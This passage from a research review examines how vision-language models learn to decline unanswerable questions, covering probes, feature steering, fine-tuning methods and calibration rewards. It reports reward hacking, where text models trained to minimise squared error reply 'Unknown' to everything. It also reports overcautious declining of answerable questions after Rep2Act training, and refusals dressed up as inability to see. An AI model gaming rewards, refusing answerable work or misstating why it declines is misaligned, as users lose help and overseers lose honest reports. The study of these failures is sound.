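| Cut scenes, altered question | 4% | 96% |

The researchers emphasise that the directions from the wall scenes carry over to other scenes better than those from the cut scenes. That holds for the left column, but in the right column every direction worked, perhaps because those scenes were harder and the model was already closer to declining. The weak results in the left column also show that a push of this size causes abstention only in some directions. The two figures for a direction steering its own set, 46% and 70%, come from a simpler keyword count.

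These results also show that steering can fail even when a probe result suggests it will work. A probe trained on cut videos separated the wall videos with an AUROC of 0.88, but steering with the direction from cut videos made the model abstain on only 2% of the answerable wall-set videos. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different layers and slightly different ways of finding the direction.

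All the steering results predate a hand check of the 226 original wall pairs, in which the researchers corrected 22 and discarded 24. They then repeated the main behavioural tests and much of the probing, but could not repeat the steering because of software problems. They expect no change in the steering results, because steering compares a model with itself on the same sample.

### Dr. No: steering a few features

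The direction *v* mixes everything that differs between two sets of items. Dr. No, the method of Hasanov and colleagues, tries to be more selective. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ aⱼdⱼ + b

Each *dⱼ* is a direction, called a feature, and *aⱼ* measures how active it is. The dictionary for LLaVA-1.6, the model in the main experiments, has 32,768 features at each layer, most of which are inactive at any moment.

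To find the relevant ones, the researchers built 25,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs, each with "Unanswerable" as an option. They made four fifths of the questions unanswerable, for example by swapping the photo or asking about an absent object. They then looked for features that were more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" than when it correctly chose an answer. On new questions, Dr. No strengthens the three best abstention features and weakens the three that best indicate answering:

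h′ = h + gα(v_abstain − v_answer)

The factor *g* ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how active the abstention features already are, so the push is weaker when the model shows no sign of abstaining.

The table compares this with the best of six methods that reject answers based on confidence. For UNK-VQA and the text tests, the score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of accuracy on answerable questions (a) and unanswerable questions (b). For MM-UPD, it is dual accuracy, the share of question pairs in which the model gets both right. The text tests used a different model, Qwen3.5-2B.

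| Test | No steering | Dr. No | Best confidence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 35.2 | 38.7 | 37.3 |
| MM-UPD, question doesn't fit the image | 53.4 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| MM-UPD, options don't fit the question | 37.2 | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| MM-UPD, right option missing | 24.6 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| Mathematics, text only | 71.1 | 77.6 | 76.1 |
| MuSiQue, multi-step text questions | 61.1 | 59.9 | 61.1 |

Dr. No did best when the question conflicted with the picture, a mismatch that also appeared in several of its practice questions. It did poorly when the picture and question were fine but the right option was missing, where ordinary confidence scores work much better. On MuSiQue, where a model finds out that information is missing only after combining several facts, Dr. No made results slightly worse. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal governs abstention, which agrees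 with the uneven steering results in TRAPSBench.

The gain on UNK-VQA came from unanswerable questions, where accuracy rose from 33% to 50%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 38% to 32%. Steering three randomly chosen features of each kind gave a score of only 35.6, so the selection of features matters. A much cruder method, adding a fixed amount to the model's score for the "Unanswerable" option, reached 38.0 at its best setting, within the margin of error of Dr. No's result. The tuning procedure had picked a different setting, which scored 36.3, so the official comparison understates how well the crude method can do.

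Dr. No's success on UNK-VQA is little evidence that its features represent doubt, because a method that only makes one option more likely, and involves no doubt, did almost equally well. When selecting the features, the researchers also kept only those unanswerable questions on which the model had chosen "Unanswerable", so the features track the decision to abstain. They had no examples in which the model registered a gap and answered anyway, which are the cases that Pramono and colleagues isolated for their probe.

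Hasanov and colleagues reworded the "Unanswerable" option to test whether the features were tied to that word, and they report gains of 3.3 to 3.6 points for every wording. One of these gains doesn't match the accuracies they print. For the option "The image does not provide enough information", those accuracies give a harmonic mean of 38.4 without steering and 36.4 with it, a loss of two points. If the accuracies are right, the new wording helped the unsteered model about as much as Dr. No did with the original wording.

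### Where probes find little

At least one search for an internal signal has failed. Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, tested InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023, on 10,000 questions from UNK-VQA. They tried token confidence, the match between image and question, several probes and combinations of these. AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.54. A more flexible probe reached 0.77 on its training data but only 0.51 on new questions, so it had mostly memorised its examples.

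They also covered the part of each image that mattered to the question and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer fell. It fell by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.03 when they covered a random area of the same size, so the model was using the relevant part of the image. But the size of the fall was no better than chance at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones (AUROC 0.50). For example, a model can rely heavily on the five visible letters of a street sign and still be unable to read the rest of the name.

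This is a limited counterexample to the idea that vision-language models generally register missing evidence. InstructBLIP is old and weak by current standards. Kim and colleagues probed a representation of the question and the module that passes visual information to the language model, whereas Pramono and colleagues searched every layer of a newer model. The test material alone probably doesn't explain their different results, since He and Chen's probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 on VAD-R, which uses unedited photographs.

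A probe can also work well on average and miss the errors that matter most. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted text-only models' false statements by cause. Some were guesses about subjects the models knew little about. Others came from strong but misleading associations, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he later lived. For one model, LLaMA-3, existing detection methods picked out the guesses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the errors due to association with only 0.48 to 0.69. The model's activations during these errors looked much like those during correct recall. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, and that this knowledge can be wrong.

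If the same is true of images, a probe would detect a gap in the evidence when the model has no strong expectation about what lies behind the wall, and miss it when the model has one. TRAPSBench has scenes that could test this. Under the standard prompt, no model abstained when asked whether a block would slide off a surface, and the permissive prompt raised the average abstention rate only to 4%. Pramono and colleagues think firm expectations about physics are the reason. Running the probe on those scenes alone would show whether the models register that evidence is missing or fill it in with what they expect.

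## Training models to decline when they cannot see

Several open models have an internal signal that evidence is missing, yet answer anyway. Training might teach a model to use that signal when it replies, or it might only teach it to say "I can't tell" without using the signal. The two outcomes look alike on questions that resemble the training data, so the most informative results are the rate of false abstention (declining when the answer is visible) and performance on unfamiliar images.

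### Fine-tuning on answerable and unanswerable questions

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show a model questions with the replies it should give, and adjust its weights to make those replies more likely. As a baseline for a more elaborate method, He and Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B this way. Their training data had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, though not in matched pairs. It combined 1,226 questions from VAD-R, 1,703 answerable questions about school science figures, and 1,703 unanswerable questions that blind people had asked about their own photos.

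They compared four styles of target reply. Short replies declined with a phrase such as "I cannot answer", while detailed ones explained what was missing. In the table, a choice is correct if the model answered an answerable question, even wrongly, or abstained on an unanswerable one.

| Training | Abstention recall | False abstention | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0% | 57% |
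| Short replies | 28% | 2% | 63% |
| Short replies after written reasoning | 73% | 19% | 77% |
| Detailed replies | 63% | 8% | 78% |
| Detailed replies after written reasoning | 65% | 12% | 77% |
| Rep2Act | 86% | 13% | 86% |

Training on a stock phrase achieved little. Adding reasoning or an explanation raised abstention recall to between 63% and 73%, but also raised false abstention. Recall exceeds false abstention by 53 to 55 points in all three of those versions, so they distinguish unanswerable from answerable questions about equally well and differ mainly in how often they decline.

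In the extra training data, the type of image also gives away whether a question is answerable, because all the added answerable questions come with science figures and all the added unanswerable ones come with photos taken by blind people. A model could learn to decline whenever a picture looks like a hurried phone photo. VAD-R wouldn't reveal this habit, because its photos all come from a single collection of a different kind. The habit would show up in an app for blind users, where the model might decline to read a legible medicine label because the photo resembles those it learned to reject.

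### Rep2Act: a decision before the answer

He and Chen's main method, Rep2Act, starts with a probe. Like Pramono and colleagues, they took the direction between the average activations for answerable and unanswerable questions. They measured these activations at the last token before the reply. A new question's score is its position along that direction. When the model had received only a photo and a question, this score separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90.

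The direction came from a different prompt, which asked whether a viewer could reliably answer the question. The scores were only slightly better under that prompt, with an AUROC of 0.92. Much the same signal is present when the model answers directly, so asking it to judge the evidence doesn't seem to create the signal.

They first tried to use this by training the model to bring its scores under the ordinary prompt closer to those under the judging prompt. This raised correct choices from 76.7% to 77.3%, or two questions in 300. Rep2Act instead works on the output, requiring the model to open its reply with A for "answerable" or U for "unanswerable", then explain its choice, and then answer or decline.

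The margin loss acts on v_A and v_U, the raw scores that the model gives to these two tokens:

margin loss = max(0, 1 − s(v_A − v_U))

Here *s* is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. Suppose glare hides the dose on a medicine label, and the model gives A a score of 3 and U a score of 2.5. The loss is 1.5, and it reaches zero only when U's score is at least 1 higher than A's.

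A model could still write U and then read out a dose. A second loss discourages this by comparing how well the correct explanation and answer follow from each opening token:

consistency loss = max(0, 0.1 − (N_wrong − N_right))

N is the average negative log-probability of the correct text after either the wrong or the right token, so a higher N means the text is less likely. The loss falls to zero once the correct text is clearly more likely after the right token than after the wrong one.

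Without these two losses, the model chose correctly 73% of the time. Adding either loss raised this to 78%, and adding both raised it to 86%. When He and Chen used only the margin loss, 11% of replies contradicted their own opening token, compared with under 1% when they used both. The finished system also averages the model's decision with that of a small classifier that takes activations from the later layers as input.

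Overall, correct choices rose after training from 56.67% to 86.33% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 59.33% to 88.67% in the 7-billion-parameter model. False abstention rose from zero to 13% in the smaller model and to 12% in the larger one, where the figure is calculated from the breakdown by question type. The smaller model never abstained on unanswerable counting questions before training, but abstained on 75% of them afterwards.

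The 7-billion-parameter model already had much of this ability before Rep2Act training. A simple classifier that read the untrained model's scores for its first word sorted 87.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.3% for Rep2Act, a difference of three questions. The gap was larger in the smaller model, where Rep2Act sorted 87.3% correctly and the classifier 80.7%. Rep2Act also trains the model to explain why it can't answer. When He and Chen used the classifier to make the smaller model begin "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because", the model often completed the sentence with a wrong reason.

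Rep2Act lowered accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points on three standard tests of visual question answering. However, He and Chen switched off the activation classifier for those tests, so they didn't measure how often the full system declines everyday questions.

### VL-Calibration: separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

Fine-tuning of this kind needs someone to label which questions are unanswerable, and the labels describe the photo rather than a particular model's limits. Reinforcement learning can use ordinary questions with known answers. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes several attempts at each question, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. RLCR, the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, scores each attempt by its correctness minus the squared error of its stated confidence.

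A single confidence score can't distinguish a misread digit from a mistake in arithmetic. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, therefore had models describe the image and state a visual confidence *v*, then reason and state a reasoning confidence *r*. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two:

c = 2vr / (v + r)

If a model is 30% confident in its reading of a label and 95% confident in its reasoning, the harmonic mean, *c*, is 46%. This is lower than the ordinary average of 62.5%, but higher than the 30% chance that the reading is right. The two confidence scores therefore can't both be literal probabilities of success, although training can still calibrate *c*.

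The reward is

R = λ₁z − λ₂(c − z)² − λ₃(v − s)²

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the λs are weights. No answer key says whether the model saw the image correctly, so *s* is an estimate. It comes from

S = log D − log H

D measures how much the model's word probabilities change when the researchers mask 80% of the image patches, and H is the token entropy of its description. A high S means that the description depends on the image and that the model generated it with little uncertainty.

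The estimate is useful but rough, predicting with an AUROC of 0.75 whether Gemini 3 Pro would judge a description correct. Xiao and colleagues also rescale S relative to the other examples in each training batch before turning it into *s*. Even if every photo in a batch were clear, some would get a low target, so *v* is better suited to ranking images than to giving the probability that the model read one correctly.

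They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and averaged the results over 13 benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC for right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.69 |
| VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.76 |

Asking for two confidence scores without the extra reward hardly changed the calibration error, which was 0.164. The improvement came from giving visual confidence its own target.

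Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with figures. Average confidence fell from 93% to 70% in the untrained model, from 94% to 53% with RLCR, and from 83% to 22% with VL-Calibration. This is a clear improvement, although a missing figure is easier to detect than a blurred one. VL-Calibration doesn't train the model to decline, so the rate of false abstention would depend on the confidence threshold a developer chose.

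### SAVOR: learning to abstain from failed attempts

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, reward abstention directly. They first fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 examples to state their confidence in the answer and in individual claims about the image. They then used reinforcement learning on about 100,000 questions, with eight attempts at each. The reward is

R = R_correct + R_cal + 0.5 R_abstain + 0.2 R_claims − 0.05 R_length

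R_cal is the negative squared error of the stated confidence, plus a bonus if calibration error in the group falls. R_claims applies the squared error to individual visual claims, and R_length discourages long replies. The abstention term is

R_abstain = +0.5 for "I am not sure" if fewer than 40% of the group's attempts are right
R_abstain = −0.3 for "I am not sure" otherwise
R_abstain = 0 for any other reply

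If the model gets a question wrong in six of eight attempts, it earns a reward for declining in the other two, so nobody has to label the question as unanswerable.

Apart from the smaller terms, declining with zero confidence earns 0.25 points on a question that the group mostly fails and loses 0.15 points on any other. A guess with honest confidence *p* earns *p*² on average, which is below 0.16 when *p* is below 40%. The model therefore does best by declining when its confidence is below about 40% and answering when it is higher. Under the reject rule, this threshold corresponds to a penalty of two thirds of a point for a wrong answer, which is far too lenient for reading medicine labels.

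Group accuracy is also an imperfect sign of uncertainty. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random will be right in at least four of eight attempts 64% of the time, and the reward then penalizes it for abstaining. There may also be a feedback loop if abstentions count as wrong attempts. Five abstentions in a group of eight would make any question count as uncertain, so a model that had begun to decline too often would receive more reward for declining.

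SAVOR also made the model's stated confidence more reliable. On the hardest part of POPE, which asks whether objects are in a photo, ordinary reinforcement learning for accuracy raised InternVL3-8B's calibration error from 0.175 to 0.272. SAVOR lowered it to 0.085 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. When Ding and colleagues withheld the least confident 10% of answers, 6.2% of the rest were wrong, compared with 10.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

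Removing the abstention reward barely affected calibration or the POPE score, but it lowered the MMHal-Bench score from 4.85 to 4.35 out of 6. "Unknown" is often the right answer on MMHal-Bench, which suggests that the model learned something from the reward about when to decline. Ding and colleagues don't report how often the model declined answerable questions.

### Reading confidence without training the reply

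Another approach leaves the model's own statements alone. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, propose a method for medical images called DualRead. They first train a vision-language model for accuracy and then freeze it. Separate classifiers estimate whether its answer is right from two internal states, one just before it begins to reply and one after it has finished. The second estimate also compares the activations for the answer with those for the parts of the image that most resemble it. DualRead combines the two probabilities through their log-odds:

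confidence = σ(½ logit p_before + ½ logit p_after)

where logit *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and σ turns the result back into a probability. Estimates of 90% before the answer and 50% after it combine to 75%.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether confidence depends on the image. They swapped a scan for another real one that gave the same question a different answer, and kept the cases where the model's answer went from right to wrong. The swap score in the table is the share of these cases in which confidence fell, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no consistent response. The results are for Qwen3-VL-2B. They trained every method on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, and used six other medical datasets as the new datasets.

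| Source of confidence | AUROC, SLAKE | Swap score, SLAKE | AUROC, new datasets | Swap score, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, no training | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Stated, trained for accuracy | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Stated, VL-Calibration | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Simple internal probe | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| DualRead | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

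RLCR taught the model to state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones on SLAKE, but that confidence hardly changed when the decisive scan did. The model may have learned which questions tend to be hard instead of which scans are hard to read. The weak response is partly because the trained models state nearly the same confidence most of the time, which produces ties. This is still a problem for a clinician, who needs the stated confidence to fall when the scan no longer supports the answer.

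DualRead never changes an answer, so it causes no false abstention until a hospital sets a threshold for referring cases to a clinician. It also doesn't make the model's stated confidence more honest. The model could still output 95% confidence in an answer to which the classifiers assign 30%, and the software's developers would have to decide which number to show.

### Rewarding the dodge

A badly designed reward can teach a model to dodge questions. Tan and colleagues showed this with text-only models by varying the weights on correctness and squared error in the reward. Their main results come from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, trained separately on two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K) and two versions of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several source texts. For one version, they removed two of the sources at random, so the evidence was sometimes missing. The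 table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| Reward | BigMath, medium | DeepMath, medium | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75% | 39% | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 75% | 0% | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 75% | 38% | 63% | 42% | 20% |

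When the reward was only the negative Brier score, a measure of squared error, accuracy was near zero on all four datasets. The paper's theory predicts this confidence reward hacking. In some of the runs where it appeared, the model ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

The third row is more worrying for a developer because the failure is less obvious. With the doubled penalty, a model does better by giving up whenever *p* is below 50%. On the modified HotpotQA, accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, which someone reading the transcripts could easily mistake for good judgement about missing evidence. But on DeepMath, the same reward led the model to give up on everything, including the easy problems. When trained for correctness alone, it got 53% of those easy problems right, so *p* must have been well above 50% for some of them.

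Whether the dodge appears therefore depends on the training questions as well as the formula. Ding and colleagues also doubled the weight on their calibration reward, and accuracy on POPE fell only slightly. POPE's questions are all yes-or-no, so a random guess is right half the time and a model gains little by giving up.

### Confidence habits that survive training

A sound reward can also fail because a model rarely produces the rewarded behaviour. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three text models that reason before answering, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses included a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also came with high confidence.

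Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model samples. If the model states a particular confidence with probability π, and that number earns an expected reward of *u* when the average is J, the training signal for that number is

π(u − J)

If a model states a particular confidence value 1% of the time, that value appears in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts, so the training signal for it is weak even if it would be the ideal reply. Wang and colleagues found that RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error but did not improve its AUROC during training. The model moved between a few values it used often to get the average right. From one mathematics test to another, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

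Their remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets the target

c = ½ × (share of the 50 answers that are right) + ½ × z

If 30 of the 50 answers are right, each right answer gets a target confidence of 80% and each wrong one gets 30%. The researchers then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value. They train the stated confidence on all the answers but the reasoning only on the right ones, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate its own mistakes.

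On mathematics, starting RLCR from this point reduced its calibration error from 14.5 to 8.6 points and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions unlike the training data, calibration error fell from 31.2 to 18.2 points, while AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Fine-tuning without the reinforcement learning lowered AUROC on those questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

### Matching stated confidence to internal confidence

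The methods so far reward a model for stating how often it is right. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead aim to match a model's stated confidence to its internal confidence, which they estimate from how consistently it repeats a claim across sampled answers. If a model repeats a wrong answer nine times out of ten, a faithful report of its confidence in that answer is about 90%.

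Training rewards this match, along with correctness and ordinary calibration. The model also has to predict F, the share of its sentences in which stated and internal confidence are close. The accuracy of that prediction is

Z = 1 − (F_predicted − F)²

When an attempt is more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the signal by 1 + Z. Among faithful attempts, this gives more weight to those whose faithfulness the model predicted correctly.

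The researchers trained on only 2,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and tested on ten text datasets, including mathematics and science. Their measure of faithfulness runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

This transferred unusually well, and accuracy did not fall in either model. But a model can faithfully report its internal confidence even when that confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. In Llama, internal confidence predicted correctness less well after the full method than after ordinary reinforcement learning, with a Brier score of 0.26 against 0.20. Liu and colleagues did not test images, where models often repeat the same misreading. A vision-language model that always misread a bag as a "pouch"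 would be perfectly faithful if it answered "pouch" with 100% confidence.

### What carried over to new kinds of images

Among the methods for images, VL-Calibration's stated confidence carried over most clearly to new benchmarks, though unevenly. Its 4-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of only 0.017 on A-OKVQA, which uses everyday photos, but 0.335 on the college-level figures of MMMU-Pro, barely better than the best earlier method's 0.340. SAVOR also did well on HallusionBench, a set of questions about illusions and misleading images, with an AUROC of 0.85. Neither result shows that either model would decline at the right times.

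On medical images, DualRead's AUROC fell from 0.95 on SLAKE to 0.67 on the new datasets, slightly below the simple internal probe's. The untrained model's stated confidence did better than DualRead on both measures on the new datasets, although it was judging a different set of answers. The second model Xie and colleagues tested did not show the same pattern. Asking the Qwen model the same question eight times gave an AUROC of 0.83 on SLAKE and 0.77 on one of the new datasets, VQA-RAD, where DualRead reached 0.73. This method requires no training on a particular kind of image, which may be why its AUROC fell less.

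He and Chen went furthest in testing actual abstention on new material. They tried Rep2Act on TUBench, which consists mostly of code, geometry and tables, and on the altered photos and questions of UNK-VQA. They emphasise its average F1 score on TUBench, which combines precision and recall on unanswerable questions. Rep2Act scored 53.3%, slightly above GPT-4o's 52.2%, but a program that declined every question would score about 65%. Accuracy under the same prompts is more informative, and it rose from 59.2% to 64.9%. Most of the gain came from the tables, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 71.8%. On ordinary photos, it fell from 71.4% to 68.2%.

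Those prompts tell the model that a question may be unanswerable. The next table shows the results without that hint. The rates for TUBench and UNK-VQA are calculated from the accuracy and average recall that He and Chen report.

| Test | Abstention recall, before → after | False abstention, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-R | 13% → 86% | 0% → 13% |
| TUBench | 9% → 22% | 4% → 10% |
| UNK-VQA | 19% → 78% | 13% → 71% |

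On TUBench, the trained model still answered most of the unanswerable questions. On UNK-VQA, it declined most of the questions, both answerable and unanswerable, and the gap between the two refusal rates grew only from six percentage points to seven. Abstention recall alone would have made the UNK-VQA result look like a great success, because it counts only the unanswerable questions.

Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because Rep2Act's scores barely separated answerable from unanswerable questions on TUBench (AUROC 0.57) and UNK-VQA (0.58), compared with 0.93 on VAD-R. The low result on UNK-VQA may partly reflect the dataset itself, since Kim and colleagues also found almost no usable signal there in an older model. But a developer who had tested Rep2Act only on VAD-R would not have known that it would decline seven in ten answerable questions on another set of photos.

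## How to tell real uncertainty from a trained habit of declining

Rep2Act's results on unfamiliar photos show that testers can't tell from high abstention recall on familiar questions whether a model has learned to notice missing evidence or only to decline. To find out, they have to change the photo, the question or the stakes, one at a time, and see which changes affect the reply.

### Four explanations for "I can't tell"

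Suppose glare covers the dose on a medicine label, and a model replies that it can't tell the dose. The model may be uncertain because it can't recover the dose from the photo. It may have a reflex to reply this way whenever there is a bright patch or blur anywhere in a photo. It may be dodging because declining earned more reward in training than trying, as it did for the text-only models that Tan and colleagues rewarded only for low squared error. Or a rule may forbid it to give doses, and it words the refusal as an inability to see.

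Each explanation predicts a different response to the same changes:

| Change | Real uncertainty | Reflex to glare | Dodge | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retake the photo without glare | Answers | Answers | May still decline | Still declines |
| Move the glare to the barcode | Answers | Declines | May still decline | Still declines |
| Blur the dose in steps | Declines once its own reading fails | Declines once the blur is obvious | Little relation to blur | No relation to blur |
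| Ask what is missing | Names the covered digits | Mentions glare, wherever it is | Gives a stock reason | Gives a stock reason or cites the rule |
| Raise the penalty for mistakes | Gives up its least reliable answers | No change | Gives up good and bad answers alike | No change |
| Force a choice | Does little better than without the photo | Is often right if the digits are legible | Is often right | Refuses again |

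These predictions assume that only one explanation applies, but a real model's behavior may have several. No single row separates all four explanations, so telling them apart takes more than one check.

### Sensitivity and willingness to decline

How often a model declines depends both on how well it can tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones and on how willing it is to decline. Psychologists face the same problem in hearing tests. A listener who presses the button at the slightest suspicion of a tone will catch more tones than a cautious listener with equally good hearing, but will also press it more often in silence.

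Signal detection theory separates ability from willingness. Imagine that each question produces some amount of doubt in the model. The amounts follow one bell curve for answerable questions and another for unanswerable ones, equally wide but shifted towards more doubt. The model declines when its doubt passes a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower c means that the model declines more readily. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, apply the standard formulas to refusals. For abstention, with H as abstention recall and F as the false abstention rate, they become

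d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(90%) is 1.28. A model that abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. A model that abstains on 90% and 40% has the same d′. The second model detects missing evidence no better than the first, but it abstains at a lower level of doubt.

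The first three rows below are invented. The last two use the averages for the three closed models that He and Chen tested on VAD-R.

| | Abstention recall | False abstention | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very reluctant to decline | 30% | 2% | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| Somewhat reluctant | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Ready to decline | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| VAD-R, answering directly | 16.3% | 2.0% | 1.07 | 1.52 |
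| VAD-R, asked outright whether the image is sufficient | 94.9% | 31.6% | 2.11 | −0.58 |

The TRAPSBench score subtracts false abstention from recall, so it would give the first model 28 points and the next two 50 each, although all three are equally sensitive.

On VAD-R, asking outright made the closed models far more willing to decline and roughly doubled their sensitivity. Their recall was 94.9% at a false abstention rate of 31.6%. If the cutoff for declining were all that had changed, recall at that rate would have been about 72%. The outright question therefore seems to help the models judge the evidence as well as lower their cutoff.

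That conclusion is tentative because these are group averages, and averaging models with different cutoffs tends to understate sensitivity. The figure for direct answering also rests on about nine false abstentions across all three models. Calculated separately for each model, d′ on the outright question is about 2.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.5 for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Simple subtraction made Haiku look less than half as good as GPT-5.4-mini, but by d′, much of that difference comes from Haiku declining more readily.

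For the eight open models, d′ under direct answering can't be determined precisely, because their false-abstention rate rounds to 0.0% and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction, which adds half a case to each count, gives a d′ of about 1.5 if the group is treated as one model with 150 answerable questions, and about 2.1 if all 1,200 replies are pooled.

Sensitivity (d′) also doesn't show what a model is uncertain about. A model that declined whenever a table had a blank cell would have an excellent d′ on TUBench, because blank cells identify the unanswerable questions there.

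### Restoring the evidence and moving the glare

If a model declines to read a label with glare on it, an obvious check is to photograph the label again without the glare. A model that declines everything, or that has a rule against giving doses, will decline again. Researchers run this check on vision models whenever they use matched pairs. However, a model that has learned to decline whenever it sees glare, whether or not it can read the label, will also pass, because the second photo makes the label readable and removes the glare at the same time.

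Separating the two takes four photos:

| | Dose legible | Dose not legible |
|---|---|---|
| Glare in the photo | Glare on the barcode | Glare on the dose |
| No glare | Clean label | Label turned away from the camera |

A model that responds to missing evidence declines both photos in the right-hand column, while a model with a trained habit of declining declines both in the top row. A benchmark that compares only a clean label with one that has glare on the dose can't distinguish the two models.

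Pramono and colleagues tried parts of this design on vision models, comparing gaps with and without a visible sign. They report that models abstained far more often when a wall or tunnel blocked the view than when a video stopped early or the outcome depended on tiny differences. They suspect that models overlook a gap when the scene looks normal, as when tumbling dice still show a colour. The results fit a reflex to visible obstructions, but a wall is also a good reason to think that something is hidden. Not every model showed this pattern, since Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained about equally often on videos with a wall and on those cut short.

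Chandu and colleagues tested the opposite case with a control in which they painted out irrelevant objects. A more direct test would blur the barcode in half the photos and the dose in the other half, with blurred patches of the same size and strength.

A model could still pass by learning to decline whenever the thing the question asks about is blurred. That habit would be much better than declining whenever there is blur anywhere in the image, and it would usually produce the right reply. It would fail when the blurred text can still be worked out, such as a smudged number halfway between 20 and 40 on a chart's axis.

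### Adding fog in steps

Gradually degrading a photo shows whether a model starts declining to answer at about the point where it can no longer identify what the photo shows. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested five small open models this way, using simulated fog. They drew a red box around one object in each of up to 1,000 photos and asked the models what it was. One prompt required the models to choose from four options, and another added a fifth option, that the image was too unclear to decide.

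The simulated fog follows a physical law. An object at distance *z* keeps this share of its contrast:

t = e^(−3.912 z / V)

*V* is the visibility, the distance at which only 2% of the contrast remains. The table shows the visibility at which each model had lost half of its advantage over guessing, and the visibility at which its rate of declining to answer had risen halfway to 100%. The second value is calculated from Fauzan and Surya's reported results.

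| Model | Accuracy halfway to chance | Declining halfway to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12 m | 14 m |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 13 m | 15 m |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 14 m | 18 m |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 12 m | 20 m |

All four models started declining when the fog was slightly thinner than the fog in which they could no longer answer correctly, as a cautious model should. The fifth, SmolVLM2, declined 96% of the questions about clear photos.

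A habit of declining whenever an image looks hazy could produce the same curves, because accuracy falls as haze increases. If the models were responding to their own limits, those with weaker vision should start declining in thinner haze. Three of the four follow that order, but Qwen3-VL-4B had the best vision and started declining first. Four models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

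A sharper test would compare how often a model declines to answer about near and distant objects in the same hazy photo. By the formula, when visibility is 15.6 m, an object 5 m away keeps 29% of its contrast, while one 15 m away keeps only 2%. A model that reacts to haze would decline equally often for both, whereas one that reacts to what it can make out would decline more often for the distant object.

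The size of the steps matters too. ImageNet-C, a standard set of image corruptions, has five levels of fog. Fauzan and Surya estimate that these correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 m. In that range, all five models were within five percentage points of their accuracy on clear photos. A test using only those levels would have given the models almost no reason to decline.

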